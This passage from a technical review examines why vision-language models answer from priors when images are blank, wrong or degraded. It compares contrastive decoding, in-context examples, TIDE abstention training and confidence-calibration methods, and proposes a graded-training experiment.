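In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni used pairs of simulated physics videos. One video in each pair showed the outcome, and the other hid it or stopped before it happened. Classifiers trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activity for one kind of problem could identify unanswerable examples of another kind, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. They did almost as well on only the cases where the model had made up an answer, so its internal activity contained information about whether a question was answerable that its answers didn't reflect.

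The researchers then took the average difference in activity between answerable and unanswerable videos and added it to the model's activity while it answered. With a prompt that allowed "I don't know", the model then declined to answer for 54% of answerable videos, up from 11%. When they subtracted the difference instead, it declined for 32% of unanswerable videos, down from 67%, so the signal affects whether the model declines to answer.

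The signal still falls short of precision as predictive processing describes it. The researchers got similar effects with a signal taken from badly posed questions about perfectly clear videos, so it seems to represent "this question has no answer" more than "this image is unreliable". They measured only whether the model declined to answer, not whether it gave the image less weight against other evidence. Precision also affects perception whether or not anyone offers a way to decline, but without the prompt that allowed "I don't know", adding the signal raised the share of answerable videos that Qwen declined only from 0% to 1%. This dependence on the prompt was weaker in Gemma and absent in LLaVA.

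Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, found a group of neurons in LLaVA-1.5 that respond differently when a word in the question matches nothing in the image. Silencing 900 of them reduced the share of correct "no" answers from 48% to 41.5%, and doubling their activity raised it to 50.5%. Their activity reflects a mismatch between word and image, so it is closer to a prediction error than to precision.

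Ahmed and colleagues found a broader signal in the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Classifiers distinguished valid images from blank and wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.83, depending on the layer, even though the model produced mirages on 45% of the blank and wrong images. This signal might represent how well the image fits the question, which is again different from how clear the image is.

*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) reports a negative result for InstructBLIP, an older model. Confidence, internal activity and several other measures all had AUROCs of 0.55 or lower when used to identify unanswerable questions. Removing the object a question was about lowered the model's confidence by 0.14, compared with 0.03 for removing a random area of the same size. The model was therefore using the image, but how much it depended on the image did not predict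 whether the question had an answer. Only 23% of the unanswerable questions were unanswerable because the image lacked the necessary information. The rest were ambiguous, hard to understand or dependent on specialist knowledge, so the results apply more to answerability in general than to image quality.

The evidence so far supports an internal signal for unanswerable questions and another for mismatches, but not one for precision. None of these experiments blurred an image in steps and checked whether an internal signal tracked the blur and controlled how much the model relied on the image.

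### One pass or repeated correction

Predictive processing describes perception as a repeated cycle of prediction and correction, but a vision-language model works differently. As Veikherman and colleagues explain, the image usually comes before the question in the input, and each position can draw only on earlier ones. The language model can therefore refer back to the image as it processes the question and generates an answer, but neither can change how it represents the image.

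Mirages don't depend on this ordering. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps the image outside the text sequence, yet Ahmed and colleagues measured a mirage rate of 71% on blank and wrong images. The training objective may matter more. It usually penalises errors only in the text, so no part of the model has to predict the image. In the theory of the brain, the absence of an expected signal is itself a prediction error, but a model that never predicted an image has no such error when the image is missing.

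A single pass can still involve some revision, because each layer builds on the one before. Zhang and colleagues read out the model's preferred answer at every layer and found that, when the model was near its balance point between image and text, the preferred answer switched back and forth between the two. This switching doesn't show that any layer compares a predicted image with the real one. The number of layers is also fixed, so the network can't keep revising until the error is small. Zhou and colleagues found that visual evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers, which leaves few layers in which to correct a mistake.

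Models that write out their reasoning before answering can consult the image again at each step. In the *TRAPSBench* tests, reasoning helped one model and hurt another. Without any instruction about declining, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% of the unanswerable items with reasoning and 34% without it. Qwen3-VL declined 29% with reasoning and 38% without. In about a quarter of the invented Qwen3-VL answers that the researchers examined, the written reasoning contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

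## Methods that make models use the image or decline to answer

Developers can correct a model that answers from the question alone by strengthening the image's influence on each answer without changing the model's parameters, or by training the model to decline when the image doesn't support an answer.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding runs a model twice for every token, once with the real image and once with a distorted copy, and favours tokens that score higher with the real image. Leng and colleagues introduced the visual version in 2023, using random noise as the distortion. If *z*(*x*) stands for the token scores with the real image and *z*(*x*′) for the scores with the copy, the new scores are

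$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,z(x) - \alpha\,z(x')$$

where α sets the strength of the correction. The difference between two tokens' scores is their log-odds.

Suppose a photograph shows a purple banana. From the question alone, the model's log-odds of "purple" over "yellow" are −2. The photograph adds 1.5, raising them to −0.5, or a 38% probability of "purple". If the noise removes all the evidence from the copy, the log-odds with the copy stay at −2. With α at 1, the new log-odds are 2 × (−0.5) − (−2) = 1, and the probability of "purple" rises to 73%.

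With the prior written as π₀ and the image evidence as *e*ᵥ, the same calculation is

$$(1+\alpha)(\pi_0 + e_v) - \alpha\,\pi_0 = \pi_0 + (1+\alpha)\,e_v$$

So the method leaves the prior unchanged and multiplies the evidence by a fixed gain of 1 + α. The table shows what a gain of 2 does to three versions of the photograph.

| Photograph | Evidence for "purple" | Probability of "purple" before | After |
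|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | +1.5 | 38% | 73% |
| So blurred that the banana looks yellowish | −1 | 5% | 2% |
| Blank | 0 | 12% | 12% |

When the image is blank, the image and its copy produce nearly the same scores, so the subtraction changes almost nothing. The model still outputs "yellow" with 88% confidence, with no indication that no banana is visible. When the image is badly blurred, the method doubles the misleading evidence, whereas a gain that worked like precision would shrink as the image got worse.

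Even for clear images, the right gain depends on how much the model underweights the image. If it already gives the image full weight, a gain of 2 counts the same evidence twice, as in circular inference. For the image weights that Basavaraj and Chandel estimated, gains of about 1.1 to 1.7 would be enough.

Many versions also discard tokens with low probability given the real image, typically those less than 0.4 times as probable as the top token. In the example, "purple" is kept because it is 0.61 times as probable as "yellow". If the prior had been −3, the ratio would have been 0.22, and the filter would have removed "purple", the right answer. With this filter, the method can therefore overturn a prior only when the image evidence has already made the right answer nearly as probable as the top token.

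### Two newer versions

Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion*, run the model on the original image and two altered copies. An outside model finds the parts of the image that matter to the question. One copy strengthens those parts and the other covers them with noise. The method adds the scores from the strengthened copy to the original scores and subtracts those from the noisy copy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, use the model's own attention to find the relevant region and mask it in a copy of the image. They then run the model on both the original and the copy, steering its last layers towards that region each time.

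The table gives results for two older models. The POPE accuracy figures from Jiang's tests are for the adversarial questions, while those from Li's are averages over three question sets, so the two methods' figures are not directly comparable.

| Method | Model | POPE accuracy | Captions that mention an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.5% → 84.0% | 51.0% → 46.0% |
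| Jiang and colleagues | InstructBLIP-7B | 75.7% → 82.2% | 58.0% → 42.0% |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.6% → 85.9% | 53.0% → 48.4% |
| Li and colleagues | InstructBLIP-7B | 77.9% → 85.0% | 56.6% → 46.0% |

Newer models sometimes gained much less. Jiang's method raised the POPE accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B by only 0.7 percentage points. Li's method reduced invented objects in long captions by 0.6 points in InternVL3-9B but by 5 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two papers report different results for the original method. In Jiang's tests, it raised LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial questions by 2.6 points. In Li's tests, it lowered the average slightly and increased the share of captions with invented objects to 58.8%. In *Look Clearly Before Answering*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate the prior from the model's early layers instead of from a distorted image, and report gains of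 up to 6.9 points on POPE.

These gains may not all come from the contrast. Li and colleagues subtract the copy's scores only when the two runs disagree strongly. Otherwise they add three times the copy's scores to the original ones, which roughly quadruples the log-odds and makes the model's choice of token much less random. They compared their method with ordinary sampling from the full distribution, so some of the improvement may come from this reduced randomness. With a blank image, the two runs should agree, and the rule would raise the banana model's confidence in "yellow" from 88% to more than 99.9%.

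Li and colleagues also found that some hallucinations do not come from the prior. When LLaVA wrongly answered that an object was present, it had often attended to something related, such as a motorcycle when the question was about a bicycle. In 136 such cases, masking the most-attended object corrected 23.5% of the errors, while masking another area of equal size corrected 2.2%. Giving more weight to visual evidence could make errors like these worse.

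### Showing the model examples

Examples in the prompt can also change how a model uses an image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures such as one of a three-legged peacock. Before asking the question, the researchers showed the model up to 32 other pictures with correct answers. They balanced the answers and, where possible, mixed ordinary pictures with altered ones, so that a model couldn't succeed by copying the most common answer.

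With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 percentage points in accuracy on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. The models must already have been able to see many of the unusual details. In much smaller models, the gains were smaller and less specific to altered pictures, and shuffling the answers in the examples made little difference, so those models probably learned little from the examples beyond the format.

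A Bayesian observer would respond to the examples in much the same way. After seeing several animals with the wrong number of legs, it should trust its knowledge of animals less in this set of pictures, which amounts to lowering the precision of the prior. When the visual evidence is poor, this leads to more errors in cases where the prior is right. Counting was the hardest task, and the 32-billion-parameter model became 32.6 points more accurate at counting legs in altered pictures but 7 points less accurate in ordinary ones, where the prior had been right.

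The examples change the prior's influence for the whole prompt, regardless of how clear the next image is. Each example also pairs an image with an answer, so the examples don't show the model when to decline.

### How TIDE teaches a model to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* introduces a two-stage training method called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). The method is based on Ahmed and colleagues' argument that the usual loss does too little to make models use images and never covers invalid images.

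In the contrast stage, the model has to match a question to the right image among five candidates. The other four are an image from the same domain (such as a different chest X-ray), one from another domain, and two that belong to other questions. If *s*(*q*, *v*) measures how similar the model's representations of a question and an image are, and *v*₀ is the right image, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(q,v_0)/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{\,s(q,v_k)/0.2}}$$

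Suppose the right image has a similarity of 0.6 and the other four each have 0.4. The right image gets 40% of the total, and the loss is 0.90. A model that ignored the images would give each image 20%, and the loss would be 1.61. Ahmed and colleagues train only the projector at this stage and don't use the answers.

A related loss provably rules out any model that ignores the image, but it compares the probabilities of the correct answer instead of similarities. A model trained with this loss as a check had a mirage rate that stayed near its original level.

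In the declining stage, each of 3,000 training questions appears four times:

- With its own image, the target is the correct answer.
- With a black image, the target is a statement that the model can't answer because the image is blank.
- With a wrong image from the same domain, the target is a statement that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.
- With an image from another domain, the target is the same statement.

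The question is the same each time, so the model must rely on the image alone to learn when to decline. This stage trains an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the language model.

### Results on 15 configurations

Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 new questions, each with the same four kinds of image. They trained three of the models more than once with different random seeds, making 15 configurations. The mirage rate on invalid images fell in every configuration, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to a range of 2.9–18.1%.

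GPT-5.5 judged the answers using captions of the images given to the models. On 420 answers that people had also labeled, it found about 96% of the mirages, but about 40% of the answers it flagged were not mirages. The true mirage rates before and after training are therefore probably lower than the reported ones.

The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four seeds. False abstention means declining a question that comes with its own image.

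| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, image from another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong image from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images from the same domain account for most of the remaining mirages.

TIDE also worked beyond its training data. When the researchers left out one training domain at a time, the average mirage rate on the omitted domains was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% with all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. However, the invalid inputs in these tests were black or wrong images. Lan and colleagues found that models can react differently when they receive no image at all, so a model that declines on black images may still invent a scan when a user attaches no image.

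### What the model has to see in training

To find out which training examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the adapter of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples and tested each version on 500 development questions.

| Training examples | All invalid images | Black | Same domain | Other domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
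| Valid images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and black | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and same domain | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and other domain | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

The first four columns of percentages are mirage rates. A model trained on valid and black images seems to learn only to recognise a black rectangle, since it still answers over 90% of the questions paired with wrong images. Training with wrong images from the same domain generalises better, since the model also learns to reject images from other domains.

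The last row shows the result of generic refusal training, in which the model learns the same words for declining but only in response to questions that can't be answered. This left the mirage rate at 77.3%, so the model had to practise declining because of the image. The wrong images didn't need careful selection, since random ones gave a mirage rate of 5.8%.

The contrast stage seems to matter much less than the declining stage. On its own, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. When the declining stage was included, the development results were about the same with the contrast stage (6.0%) as without it (6.1%). The researchers did not test the declining stage alone on the other models, so the contrast stage might help those models more.

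TIDE mainly changes when the model answers. It did not make the model better at reading images. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models depend on the image, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within chance.

### The cost of declining too often

False abstention varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages declined the most valid questions. It varied even more for InternVL3-8B, where one run had a mirage rate of 13.5% and false abstention of 6.2%, while another reduced mirages to 2.9% but declined 44.3% of valid questions. The second run's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35.9%.

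In signal detection terms, these runs differ more in criterion than in sensitivity. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the score of the token that begins a refusal, which reduced one run's false abstention rate from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised its mirage rate from about 6% to 10.3%. When the adjustment equalized two runs' false abstention rates, their mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points, down from 8.1. A developer can therefore correct much of the variation between runs after training, but has to decide how many unnecessary refusals to accept.

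A separate detector can also determine when the model declines to answer. In tests on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers compared TIDE with a detector based on SigLIP, a model that scores how well images and text match, and with a probe that reads Qwen's internal activity.

| Method | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
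| TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| SigLIP detector | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Internal-activity probe | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |

TIDE prevented about as many mirages as the detectors but kept more correct answers. Some of that advantage may come from ordinary training, since training on valid images alone also raised accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest mirage rate of the ten models before training, which makes it the easiest for a detector to correct. Across 13 comparable configurations with matched false abstention, TIDE had clearly fewer mirages than the SigLIP detector in nine and clearly more in one.

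Prompts caused more false abstention. Instructing the model to abstain when necessary reduced mirages to 7.0%, but the model also declined 38.0% of valid questions. Asking it to judge first whether the image supported the question reduced mirages to 0.8%, but it then declined 71.4% of valid questions.

### Does declining show that the model has learned precision?

TIDE trains a model to make a yes-or-no judgement about whether an image is valid, but precision is a matter of degree. A slightly blurred X-ray should make a model somewhat less confident and lead it to give other evidence somewhat more weight, though it need not make the model decline to answer.

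One result suggests that the training had a graded effect. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, the share of questions declined rose from 22.2% to 74.8% for the model with only the declining stage, and from 29.2% to 63.0% for the model with both stages. TIDE had not trained the model to decline blurred images. When Zhou and colleagues blurred images for models without TIDE's training, those models often kept their answers.

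But a yes-or-no rule, such as declining whenever an image's clarity falls below a fixed level, could produce the same gradual rise. Large objects stay recognisable under more blur than small print, so different questions would cross that level at different amounts of blur. The rates also don't show whether the model declined the questions it would have got wrong, or how confident it was when it answered.

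### Training confidence on damaged images

Other methods train the model's confidence directly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, added noise to the object that a question was about and trained the model to state a matching confidence. For a target confidence of *c* percent, the number of noise steps is

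$$T_c = T_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right)$$

so an object with 30% of the maximum noise has a target of 70%. On the adversarial questions in POPE, calibration error fell from 47.7 to 39.5 percentage points in Qwen2-VL and from 37.9 to 24.0 in Phi-3.5. Spreading the noise over the whole image did not help, perhaps because it didn't teach the model which part of the image mattered.

This target is graded by the amount of noise, not the strength of the evidence. At 50% noise, a bus may still be obvious while a fork is no longer visible. The target at maximum noise is also wrong. An ideal observer with no evidence about whether a dog is present should return to its prior, which is rarely zero.

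Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing an exact confidence for each image. They show the model a clean image and a damaged copy and penalise it unless its confidence is lower for the copy. If *c*₀ and *c*ₛ are its confidence in the two cases and *s* is the severity of the damage, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\; c_s - c_0 + m + k\,s)$$

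The constants *m* and *k* set how large the gap should be. With *m* at 0.05 and *k* at 0.2, for example, damage of severity 0.4 requires a gap of 0.13. A model that is 90% confident about the clean image and 85% confident about the copy has a gap of 0.05, so its penalty is 0.08.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding this penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning reduced calibration error by 2.4 percentage points on clean images and 2.6 on severely damaged ones. These nearly equal improvements suggest that the model mostly became less confident in general, because learning to track image quality should have helped more on damaged images. For InternVL-3.5-8B, the same penalty slightly increased the error on severely damaged images.

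The damage may also have been too mild. Without the new penalty, Qwen's accuracy was 63.0% on clean images and 61.8% on severely damaged ones, so an ideal observer's confidence would hardly have changed. The penalty pushes the model toward lower confidence whether or not it can still answer. Cui and colleagues also compared training at five fixed levels of damage, and the two mildest gave better calibration at every level they tested. This casts doubt on training on extremes alone, but none of the five versions was trained on a range of levels.

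*VL-Calibration* (2026) comes closer to measuring evidence. It hides 80% of an image's patches and records how much the model's output changes. It gives the model a high score for visual certainty if the change is large and the original output is concentrated on a few possibilities, then uses the score as a training signal. The score is useful because it doesn't rely on the assumption that all noise does equal harm. However, a model that confidently misreads an image can also score highly.

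Good calibration after this kind of training does not guarantee that confidence depends on the evidence. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's written description of an image with a different one before asking for its confidence. Confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases for the original Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82% to 90% after VL-Calibration training. That might be reasonable, because the model still had the image. But confidence also barely changed in 78% to 89% of cases when the researchers replaced the answer, although a wrong answer deserves less confidence than a right one. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can achieve a low calibration error just by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty.

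### An experiment on graded training

A direct experiment would train the same model on the same questions in three ways and vary only what it learns about damaged images.

| Version | Training images | What the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Clear and black | An answer and a confidence |
| Graded | Clear, black and several levels between | An answer and a confidence |
| Graded images, yes-or-no target | Same as the graded version | An answer, or a refusal once the object is unrecognisable |

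All three versions should have the same number of examples and training steps. The third would show whether any benefit comes from seeing partly damaged images or from learning a graded response to them. To find where each image becomes unrecognisable, researchers could use the method in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), which increases blur, noise and compression together until the model fails to identify the subject.

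For the versions that give a confidence, the training penalty could be (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time on images with a given amount of damage, the average penalty is 0.24 for a confidence of 0.4 and 0.49 for a confidence of 0.9. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the confidence equals the model's actual chance of being right. On a black image, the model could still give its best guess from the question, but with a confidence that matches how often such guesses are right.

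The test should cover the full range of image damage. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) provides a suitable scale of 15 levels of noise or blur, from the original image to a black one, and tests models with and without an option to decline. The middle levels matter most because *Knowing When Not to Answer* found that models tended to decline when evidence was absent but tried to answer when it was only degraded. The test should also include wrong images, questions with no image, and types of damage not used in training, such as fog or darkness.

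At each level, researchers would record accuracy, how often the model declines, and its internal and stated confidence, which Ferdous found can differ. Each question should appear at every level, so that a model can't do well by learning which questions are hard. Running at least five seeds per version would help, because false abstention varied so much in TIDE.

If graded training teaches something like precision, confidence should follow accuracy through the middle levels, including under fog and darkness, and the blind-spot width should shrink towards zero. If the improvement appears only with noise and blur, the model has learned to recognise those kinds of damage. If confidence falls by the same amount on clear images, the model has just become more cautious.

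A final test would add a passage that contradicts the image, although none of the versions trained with passages. Each question would have two equally likely answers, and the model would be told, correctly, that the passages are right 80% of the time. When the image is clear enough for the model to be right 95% of the time from the image alone, the odds are 19 to 1 for the image's answer and 4 to 1 for the passage's, so the model should give the image's answer a probability of 83%. When blur reduces its accuracy to 60%, it should give the passage's answer a probability of 73%. A model that had learned only when to decline would not necessarily switch answers at the right level of blur. If the graded version switched more accurately than the others, its training would have changed how it weighs evidence as well as how it reports confidence.
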